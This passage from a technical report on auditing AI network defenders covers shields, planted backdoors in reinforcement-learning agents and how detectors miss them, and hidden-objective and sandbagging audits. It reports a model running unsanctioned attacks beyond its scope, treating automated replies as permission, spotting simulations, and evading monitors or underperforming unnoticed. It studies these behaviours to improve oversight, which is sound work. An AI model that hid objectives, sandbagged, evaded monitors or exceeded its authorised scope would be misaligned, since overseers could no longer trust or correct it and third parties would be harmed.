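Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that a safe defence exists in all five configurations. Their learners trained and played inside the shield, so the results don't show what either would do without it. Adding a shield only after training can also reduce performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that the agent may already have learned a strategy that conflicts with the shield, whereas an agent trained with the shield learns to work within it.

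Against evasive behaviour, the filter has an advantage over a proof that the unfiltered policy is safe. The filter blocks a forbidden action whatever made the policy choose it, whereas the proof covers behaviour set off by a hidden trigger only if the model includes that trigger.

### Using a shield as a test

An auditor can also leave the filter off and count how often the policy picks a forbidden action. In the example, this happens in 2% of decisions with an infected database and a clean backup. With the weights, the auditor can skip the sampling and add up the probability of all forbidden actions in each position:

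F(s) = Σ π(a | s), over every action a that the shield forbids in s.

The five-machine network has at most 23,858 winning positions under the standard rules, so an auditor could check them all in under half a minute at a millisecond per decision. If F is zero in every position the policy can reach, the check proves that the policy is safe without a filter. A policy that samples its actions from a softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the auditor would have to calculate its overall risk by model checking instead.

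A forbidden action isn't necessarily a violation, because it only gives a capable attacker a way to force one, and a weaker attacker might not manage it. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) found that the number of necessary interventions didn't always match the number of violations the unfiltered policies committed. The number of interventions also depends on how strict the shield is. Across the study's eight control systems, one method of building shields averaged 313 interventions and another averaged 473. An auditor should therefore report the unfiltered policy's violations alongside its forbidden choices.

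When the policy chooses a forbidden action, the auditor also has to decide whether to let it go ahead or replace it with a permitted one. Letting it go ahead may take the episode outside the winning region, where the shield has no permitted moves to compare with the policy's choices. Replacing it avoids this, but the policy then meets situations it would not have reached by itself.

When testing for aggressive responses, the type of forbidden action matters more than the total. Waiting while the database is infected is an under-reaction, and the example's rules did not forbid isolating a healthy backup. Hsain and Almuhammadi's specification likewise permits a defender to isolate healthy machines as long as three stay in operation. An auditor would need to add a rule against isolating a clean machine. Under that rule, the defender on the three-machine network could still isolate the infected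 database, so the model allows a defence that is both safe and restrained.

### Where the model departs from the network

Hsain and Almuhammadi state that their method assumes known, deterministic transitions, full observation by both players and alternating turns, but real networks meet none of these assumptions.

A model of the network could easily leave out a forgotten VPN link. A shield computed without that link would treat 128 positions as winning even though the attacker could force a violation from them. It isn't clear whether a filtered defender would ever enter those positions. Actions can also fail or take time. In the three-machine game, isolating the database works at once, but if it took an extra turn, the attacker would infect the backup first. CybORG makes some valid actions fail at random, and a Restore in CAGE 4 takes five steps.

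When transitions are uncertain, shields use probabilities instead of guarantees. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the chance that each action leads to a violation within a limited number of steps, and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one. It limits the number of steps partly because modelling errors can add up over time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training. In most of its test environments, its shield allowed about as many violations as a shield given the true probabilities. On a live network, however, violations during learning would be real. Earlier estimates would also go out of date if networks and adversaries change over time, as *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* assumes.

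The assumption of full observation is harder to relax. *Shielded Analysis* defines a machine's status as "compromised" when it has an intrusion that the defender doesn't know about, yet the shield needs that status to decide which moves to permit. A defender on a real network has only alerts and scans. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) models this limited view for CAGE 2, where the defender may have to analyse a machine to learn whether an intruder is on it.

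Suppose infections in the three-machine network raise no alert. After the attacker's first turn, the defender can't tell whether the database is infected. If it is, the defender must isolate the database or the backup immediately, because analysing first would give the attacker time to infect the backup. The defender can therefore guarantee the original specification only by isolating a machine that may be healthy, so requiring a guarantee can produce the over-response that the auditor is trying to rule out. With the extra rule against isolating clean machines, no move is safe in both cases, and the defender can't guarantee the specification at all.

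A defender with incomplete information may also need to remember past observations, which adds its memory to the states the auditor has to check. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) sample the memory states that such a policy actually reaches. Their method gives the auditor a statistical estimate of how often the policy misbehaves, with a bound on the error, rather than a proof.

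Real attackers don't wait for their turn either. If the attacker could move twice before the defender responded, it would infect the database and then the backup, so the starting position of the three-machine game would be lost for the defender. An auditor can solve the game again with extra attacker moves to find out how large a speed advantage the defence can tolerate. Solving the game is practical only for small networks, because every added machine multiplies the number of positions by five. With the thirteen machines of CAGE 2, the game would have about 59 billion positions.

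## Backdoored agents: can an audit find behaviour that was planted?

Researchers can test an audit method, such as a search for attackers, by checking whether it finds a fault planted in copies of the defender. They train some agents to misbehave under a condition they choose, mix them with normal agents, and see which ones an auditor or automatic detector picks out. Because they know which agents they trained to misbehave, they can count how many it misses.

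Suppose an auditor examines 40 defenders, 20 of which have a planted fault. The auditor identifies 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one normal defender, so the miss rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Because the sample has only 20 faulty agents, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 1% to 32%.

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes early tests of this kind. Its developers counted a game-playing agent as successfully altered only if its average reward was about 50 in normal games and less than −50 in games with the planted condition. Without that check, a detector might be marked as missing a fault that the agent never learned. The software shares its name with TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial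 Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's findings.

### How a backdoor gets into an agent

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger appears. It might make a network defence agent wipe a healthy server, but an intruder would often benefit more if the agent ignored a compromised one.

*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, examines where backdoors can enter. The company that trains the agent may plant one, or someone may tamper with a software library used in training. Someone may also alter a finished agent's weights and share the altered copy online. Vyas also simulated a backdoor that enters through memory faults while the agent is running, but did not test it on physical hardware.

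Each check covers only some of these routes. If the auditor records a cryptographic hash of the weights, the organisation can later confirm that it is installing the same agent. But the hash will still match if the backdoor was already there during the audit, and it won't reveal changes made later in the running machine's memory.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes triggers that are patterns within an observation from those that are sequences of moves by an opponent. For a network defender, such a sequence might be an intruder scanning four machines in an unusual order. A defender that sees only the current observation can respond to the sequence only if that observation contains some trace of the earlier scans.

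### Why ordinary test episodes miss it

If a trigger appears in one episode in a million, the chance of meeting it in 3,000 random test episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000 ≈ 0.3%.

However rare the trigger is in tests, whoever planted it may be able to produce it at will on a live network.

Average scores don't help much in finding a backdoor. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) planted backdoors in agents for several tasks, including network defence, with little effect on the agents' normal performance.

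Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, compared a normally trained agent with a backdoored one in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. They trained the backdoored agent to walk into the lava whenever the lava squares formed a cross. Over 1,000 episodes without a cross, both agents reached the goal about 95% of the time. The cross is an in-distribution trigger, meaning that the environment's ordinary rules can produce it but almost never do.

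### Filtering the observations

One defence, proposed by Bharti and colleagues in 2022, tries to filter out the trigger before it reaches the policy. The filter uses observations from clean episodes to find the main directions in which they vary, then discards the part of each new observation that lies outside those directions. If the columns of E are those directions, the policy receives EEᵀs instead of the observation s.

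Suppose a defender observes the traffic entering and leaving a server, and the two are always equal in clean episodes. The filter replaces both numbers with their average. A trigger of 5 in and 1 out becomes 3 and 3, which is an ordinary reading, so the backdoor is not activated. A trigger of exactly 4.17 in and 4.17 out passes through unchanged, however rare it is, because the two numbers are already equal.

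Vyas and colleagues found this weakness in Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out tiles. When the trigger was a white square in the corner of the screen, the filter restored the agent's performance once it had about 21,000 clean samples. When the trigger was a missing tile, the agent's score barely improved, however many samples or directions they used. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

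### Reading the network's activations

The researchers then recorded the activation (the number a neuron outputs) of each of the 256 neurons in the MiniGrid agent's policy network when the agent could see the goal and when it could see the cross. Several neurons' activations stayed close to zero for the goal but moved far from zero for the cross. The trigger had a clear effect on the network even though it was hard to distinguish from ordinary scenery in the observation.

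They built a detector from 64 neurons, using 10,000 clean episodes to learn each neuron's normal range. In the best version, the range ran from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The detector flags an episode if

Σᵢ 1[hᵢ < lᵢ or hᵢ > uᵢ] > k,

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its normal range, and k is the number of unusual neurons the detector tolerates. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one.

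The researchers tried nine sets of percentile limits and up to 80 values of k, and needed episodes with known triggers to tell which combination worked best. An auditor could use clean episodes to choose a k that keeps false alarms at 3%, but wouldn't know what share of triggers the detector caught. The choice of limits may not matter much, since Vyas reports that the detector separated clean episodes from triggered ones well with all nine sets.

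The detector can flag a trigger only after it appears, which is a more serious problem for an audit. In 3,000 random episodes, it would raise about 90 false alarms, and there would be only a 0.3% chance that the one-in-a-million trigger had appeared. The detector is more useful as a monitor on a live network, where it could hand control to a person before the agent does much harm.

It is also unclear whether the detector responds to the planted behaviour or to an unusual scene. Showing the same crosses to the normally trained agent would help to tell which. If that agent's neurons also left their usual ranges, the detector would be responding to the unusual scene.

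### Backdoors that survived retraining

Two other defences, SHINE and BIRD, try to identify the trigger from the agent's observations and then retrain the agent to ignore it. Vyas tested them on Atari agents with three kinds of backdoor. The table gives the agents' average scores with the trigger present, after each defence was applied. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Defence and game | Planted during training | Weights altered after training | Simulated memory faults |
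|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE, Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | −20.7 |
| SHINE, Breakout | 330 | 5 | 35 |
| SHINE, Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 142 |
| BIRD, Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | −19.3 |
| BIRD, Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 18.9 |
| BIRD, Space Invaders | 548 | 213.5 | 262.5 |

Both defences worked against the older backdoor, which was planted during training, but failed against the two newer ones. The thesis text gives different values for some of these scores, such as 40 instead of 190 for Space Invaders under SHINE, but the pattern is the same. Vyas did not run the activation detector on the newer backdoors, so it is not known whether it would detect them.

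The agents with altered weights may also be easier to spot in ordinary tests than their reported scores would indicate. They kept 100% of normal performance in three of four games, but Vyas disabled the altered weights for observations without a trigger when measuring those scores. An auditor would test the agent with those weights active, and might see it play worse.

In Breakout, the agent with altered weights lost nearly 99% of its score when the trigger was present, although it took the planted action only 40% of the time. An auditor who looked only for a single action repeated at every step could therefore underestimate the damage.

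*PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify suspicious steps, and proposes a detector that checks each step as it happens. In a 500-step CAGE 4 episode, a backdoored defender could wipe dozens of machines before SHINE has enough data to raise an alarm.

### Searching for a trigger before deployment

An auditor would rather find the backdoor without waiting for its trigger. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

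Learned defenders can be small enough to make both approaches plausible. The winning CAGE 2 entry had about 21,000 weights. For some triggers, an auditor could try every pattern. With nine possible readings for each of thirteen machines, there are 6,318 patterns that involve two machines. Inserting each one into 1,000 recorded observations would take under two hours at a millisecond per decision. Patterns across three machines would take about two and a half days, and those across four nearly eight weeks. The auditor would look for a pattern that makes the defender restore a quiet server in almost every context, or leave a clearly infected one alone.

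The search described above would miss triggers that depend on the order of events. *Plan2Cleanse* instead searches through sequences of an opponent's moves, and it doesn't need the agent's weights. In simulated mobile-phone networks, it raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61 percentage points. The agents in those tests were not defending against intruders, but the approach would suit an auditor who can only run the agent.

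An auditor who finds a backdoor may not be able to repair the agent. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the hidden behaviour may remain after an attempt to remove it. Training a new defender from trusted code would usually be safer.

### From games to network defence

In his thesis, Vyas tested his detector and backdoors only in MiniGrid and Atari games. He proposes moving both to CybORG, where a trigger could be an unusual combination of readings in the defender's observation. He knows of one earlier backdoor in a CAGE 2 agent but considers it unrealistic, and notes that its developers did not test it against the leading defences.

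No one appears to have published a test of a backdoor detector on a learned network defender. The 92% from MiniGrid is therefore a poor estimate of how the detector would perform on such an agent. Reese and colleagues found that detectors that worked in one field often failed in another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

### Accidental triggers in the simulator

A policy can acquire something like a backdoor without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans and give the example of an image classifier that learns to associate cows with grass. They report that some of the programme's methods can help find these as well as planted ones.

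The simulator is an obvious source of false associations for a learned defender. Suppose every simulated machine gives the same scan result after a Restore, while real machines give slightly different results each time. The policy may have learned to treat any difference as a sign of infection. On a live network, it would then restore a machine, see an unfamiliar scan result and restore it again. This loop would never occur in the simulator, however many episodes the auditor ran.

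Here the trigger is the absence of something that was always present during testing. A planted trigger may be rare on a live network, but this condition would be met from the first day. An organisation would probably notice the resulting behaviour sooner, though perhaps only after the defender had reset many machines.

Simulator bugs can cause the same problem. *CybORG++* (2024) provides a debugged version of CAGE 2, so auditors can easily run the same trained defender in the original and debugged versions, against the same attacker, and compare how it uses the restore action. A large difference would suggest that the defender relies on a bug. A small difference would not rule out reliance on features that both versions share, such as a scripted attacker and a fixed set of thirteen machines. To check for that, auditors would need to vary those features or move the defender to a network of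 real machines.

### Habits with no trigger

Detectors that work on planted behaviour may fail on bad behaviour learned in ordinary training. The MiniGrid agent had learned two opposite responses to lava, and the cross determined which one it used, so it is unsurprising that the cross strongly affected some neurons. A defender that restores machines too readily because its reward penalised restoring too lightly has no such trigger. It may use the same neurons in the same way whether or not a restore is justified.

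The activation detector would also have difficulty detecting this defender's needless restores, because it learns what is normal from the agent's own clean episodes, which would be full of them. Counting restores against the true state, as in the CAGE 4 audit, would be a much better way to find the habit.

The detector might do better with an accidental trigger. If a live network pushed many of the defender's neurons outside the ranges they had in the simulator, the detector would flag episode after episode. That would be a useful warning that the defender was operating outside the conditions of its tests, but it wouldn't show whether the defender's actions were harmful.

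Researchers could make planted tests more relevant to bad habits by planting some behaviours without triggers. They could train copies of a defender with the penalty for Restore reduced by 10%, 50% and 90%, confirm that these copies restore healthy machines more often, and mix them with normally trained ones. Auditing the mixed set would show how large an excess of restores has to be before an audit can detect it.

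## Language-model defenders: tests for hidden objectives and out-of-scope action

Developers can use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, as a network defender without training it in a simulator. They describe the job in a written prompt, convert each observation into text, and carry out the action the model writes in reply. An auditor can question such a defender and read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but can do neither with a small policy network. However, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested.

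Formal proof is not yet feasible for these defenders. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in most of the audits below, has about 70 billion weights, over three million times as many as the winning CAGE 2 entry, and its input can be any text. The prompt is also part of the defender. Editing one sentence of it can change the defender's behaviour without changing the weights, so an audit result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that was tested.

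### Language models in CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used language models to control CAGE 4 agents. The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert defending a network and did not mention a simulation or a reward. At each step, the model received a summary of its last action, any suspicious activity in its segment and short coded messages from the other agents. It replied with an action and a reason. It had no record of earlier alerts, so it couldn't follow a rule such as waiting for a second alert before restoring a machine.

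A team of five agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for a team using a version of KEEP. The language models did worse than no defence at all against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting critical services. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per experiment, but the overall gap is too large to be chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do considerably better.

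The language models were also about 104 times slower, taking 4,705 seconds per experiment. At that speed, 3,000 clean episodes would take at least 81 days unless the auditor ran them in parallel.

The model that scored best when it controlled one agent alongside four KEEP agents was o3-mini. It mostly placed decoys and analysed machines, and it avoided Restore. This may be because the prompt included an explanation that restoring machines and blocking traffic disrupt users. An auditor could delete that explanation and count the restores again. A sharp rise would mean that the defender's restraint depends on the explanation, which any administrator might later edit.

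Castro and colleagues say that KEEP, too, uses Restore only as a last resort, which is hard to reconcile with the 77 restores per episode that Rice and colleagues counted. Castro and colleagues trained their own version of KEEP and examined one agent in one episode, so both accounts may be accurate.

The researchers sorted 499 of the model's stated reasons into four groups by similarity. In the largest group, of 202 decisions, the model had seen nothing suspicious and was placing decoys or checking machines. In another, it sometimes removed processes as a precaution because a different agent had reported malicious activity. An auditor looking for over-response should examine these removals closely, since the evidence came from another part of the network.

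Some of the model's stated reasons were wrong. It attributed a message to agent 4 when agent 3 had sent it, and it sometimes changed the meaning of an action. In earlier trials that did not define the Remove action, models took it to mean disconnecting the machine. A defender that makes such an error could disrupt the wrong part of the network and give a fluent justification. The auditor can catch these errors by comparing each stated reason with the logged observation.

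### Blinded searches for a planted objective

That comparison won't reveal an objective that the model leaves out of its stated reasons. To test whether auditors can uncover one, researchers plant an objective in a model, train the model to conceal it, and have the auditors investigate without telling them what it is. Tests with planted backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents use the same approach.

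In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores the model's answers. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but all four teams investigated the same model, so the result gives little indication of how often auditors would find other objectives.

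Access to the training data could make such a search much easier. In one method of planting a behaviour, adapted from that exercise, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour, then trained the model on them. An auditor could find the behaviour by searching the text of those documents, but with only the model would have to guess what to ask. The documents would also reveal the behaviour however well the model had learned to deny it. For a defender trained by reinforcement learning, the reward and simulator code play a similar role.

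AuditBench tests the harder case, in which the auditor cannot see the training data. It consists of 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through documents in some models and through example conversations in others. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One trained the model on answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

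The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model for a fixed time and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with words the auditor chooses, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the assisted versions of these tools, another language model generates many varied prompts and returns all the results.

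| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The assistance mattered because the agent used the plain tools badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also misled the agent. For example, the "honesty" adjustment often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

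The agent testing a model could also fail to follow up on useful evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. A tool that reads the network's activations found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the testing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents without a penalty for confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations with the penalty. With these latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor can't know which kind of training a real hidden objective would resemble, so these figures are a poor estimate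 of the chance of finding one in a defender.

One of the planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to people who identify themselves as Anthropic researchers, and to behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. With assisted user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditor could try something similar on a language-model defender by having it write the kind of alerts and operator messages it would receive. If many of them mentioned a particular server or maintenance window, the auditor could include it in the next test. This method can't be used on a small policy network, which produces only actions.

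The success rates don't measure false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and a run can count as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. Suppose the agent finds a particular behaviour in a defender in one run out of 16 on average. Running it 16 times gives a 64% chance of at least one success, but leaves the auditor with up to 160 guesses to check.

### Deliberate underperformance

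*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that false alarms were a serious problem in its tests for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led the study. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. Two of the five performed worse than they could on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had no such fault. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

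In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a network's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three innocent models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, which made their wrong answers look like honest mistakes. The innocent models' quirks made them look suspicious and set off the probes.

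The blue team then had another 80 hours, during which it could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the affected task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

A defender that does nothing will never restore a healthy machine, so underperformance can look like restraint. To check whether a restrained defender is capable of more, an auditor could train a copy on a few good incident responses and see how much better it defends the network. Those responses would need to cover the situations in which the defender is underperforming, because Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations from tasks on which the models weren't sandbagging did not restore performance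 on tasks on which they were. An auditor who never demonstrated how to protect the backup server might therefore miss that the defender had been deliberately neglecting it.

The test is less useful for detecting over-response. Training a copy on examples of restraint might remove a habit of wiping healthy machines, but it wouldn't reveal whether the original had that habit. A correct incident response is also harder to define than a correct exam answer, and Taylor and colleagues used only tasks with clear answers. They also caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that learn to underperform on their own.

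### Testing whether a model stays within its scope

In a scope test, the auditor gives the model a task with stated limits and records whether it acts outside them. The auditor only needs to observe what the model does, not discover its objective. Acting outside the authorised scope is one form of aggressive response.

AISI developed a test of this kind after AI agents in its cyber evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in July 2026. According to OpenAI, some of whose models were involved, the agents had live internet access but nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it. The later tests ran entirely in simulation.

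*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models went beyond the simulated networks they were permitted to attack and attacked outside software projects. The models had to solve a practice hacking challenge, so they acted as attackers rather than defenders. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it.

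A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's classifiers for blocking harmful cyber activity switched off. The figures may be too low, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still at an early stage.

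GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced this behaviour in early tests, it attacked an outside target in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions added that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs. The 95% interval for the second rate is about 2% to 20% if the runs are treated as independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because some runs repeated the same scenario.

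An auditor could run the same paired test on a defender, once with a general description of its responsibilities and once with an explicit list of the machines it may isolate. A large difference in violations between the two runs would show that the wording needs to be precise. Any violations in the run with the explicit list would show that an instruction isn't enough, and that the organisation should also give the defender an account that can't issue commands to machines outside the list.

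In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. An organisation that requires a person to approve each server wipe should test what its defender does when the reply is an out-of-office message or an automatic acknowledgement, because the defender might ask first, as required, and still wipe the server without anyone's approval.

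OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's scenarios were unusually difficult hacking challenges, so both results can be right. A defender might likewise stay within its authority during routine alerts but exceed it after several failed attempts to remove an intruder. An auditor should therefore report the rates for ordinary and difficult incidents separately.

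*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber use, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

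### When the model recognises the test

Souly and colleagues think the main limitation of their results is simulation awareness, the possibility that a model behaves differently because it has noticed signs of a simulation. GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real. It correctly pointed out some errors in the simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason for attacking.

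The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate if the relevant numbers are known. Let q be the share of episodes in which the model believes it is in a test, v₁ its violation rate in those episodes, and v₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

V = q·v₁ + (1 − q)·v₀.

Suppose a defender believes it is in a test in 80% of test episodes and 5% of live ones. If it commits a violation in 1% of the episodes it believes are tests and 20% of the others, the auditor will measure a rate of 4.8%, while the live rate is about 19%. If the two violation rates are swapped, so that the defender is more careless when it believes it is in a test, the auditor will measure 16.2%, while the live rate is about 2%. The test can therefore understate or overstate the live rate, and an auditor can't correct for this without knowing how the belief affects the defender's behaviour.

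Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough estimate of q, because the model may not write down everything that affects its choice. It may also use the simulation as an excuse. In one case, GPT-6 Astra wrote that a file fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Souly and colleagues add that attacking an outside target breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real.

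Making tests more realistic should help, but they are still far from realistic enough. In research on whether models would sabotage safety work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. This shows that the models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted. In another experiment, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out some of its research activities.

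Disguising a test range from a defender may be harder still, because the defender's job is to inspect machines, logs and traffic. Testers could instead show it observations from a live network and record its orders without carrying them out. But after a few orders, the defender might notice that they had no effect.

### How far to trust written reasoning

A needless Restore looks the same whatever caused it, but a defender's written reasoning can help identify the cause. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish a mistake, where a system doesn't realise it will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. If a defender writes that a server is clean and then wipes it, a faulty sensor is an unlikely explanation. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes described a target as out of scope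 and attacked it anyway, which makes it less likely that the model misunderstood the scope.

Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform in evaluations without being noticed, it could do so. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, but it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

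Shah and colleagues warn that a developer who penalises a model in training whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour may accidentally teach it to hide that behaviour instead of giving it up. Before relying on a defender's written reasoning, an auditor should ask whether the developer used that reasoning in training.

Automated readers can also miss relevant statements. AISI's tools sometimes overlooked places where GPT-6 Astra identified its environment as simulated, because the model's reasoning style differed from that of earlier models. The researchers got better results by checking each message separately.

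As with SHAP scores, the safest approach is to treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If a defender's stated reason for restoring a server is a malware alert, the auditor can remove the alert, leave everything else unchanged and run the decision 20 times. If the defender still restores the server in most of the runs, the alert was not the main cause.

### Adapting the tests to network defence

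None of these audits for hidden objectives involved a network defender, but researchers could run such an audit in CAGE 4. They might prepare ten copies of a language-model defender and train four to restore the same healthy server whenever a particular zone goes quiet. The other six would have harmless quirks, such as a preference for one type of decoy. Auditors would investigate all ten without knowing which were faulty, and the researchers would count missed faults and false alarms. The researchers could confirm each planted fault by checking the log of completed restores against the network's true state, without needing a language model to judge whether a description of the fault was close enough. The same design would work for small policy networks, although auditors could examine only their behaviour and activations.

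Testing whether a defender stays within its scope would require a different environment from CAGE 4, which gives each agent a fixed list of actions on its own part of the network. Even a badly behaved defender there has few ways to exceed its authority. A language-model defender with a command line and an internet connection would have many more. To test one, the auditor has to simulate the systems the defender isn't supposed to touch and make them reachable.
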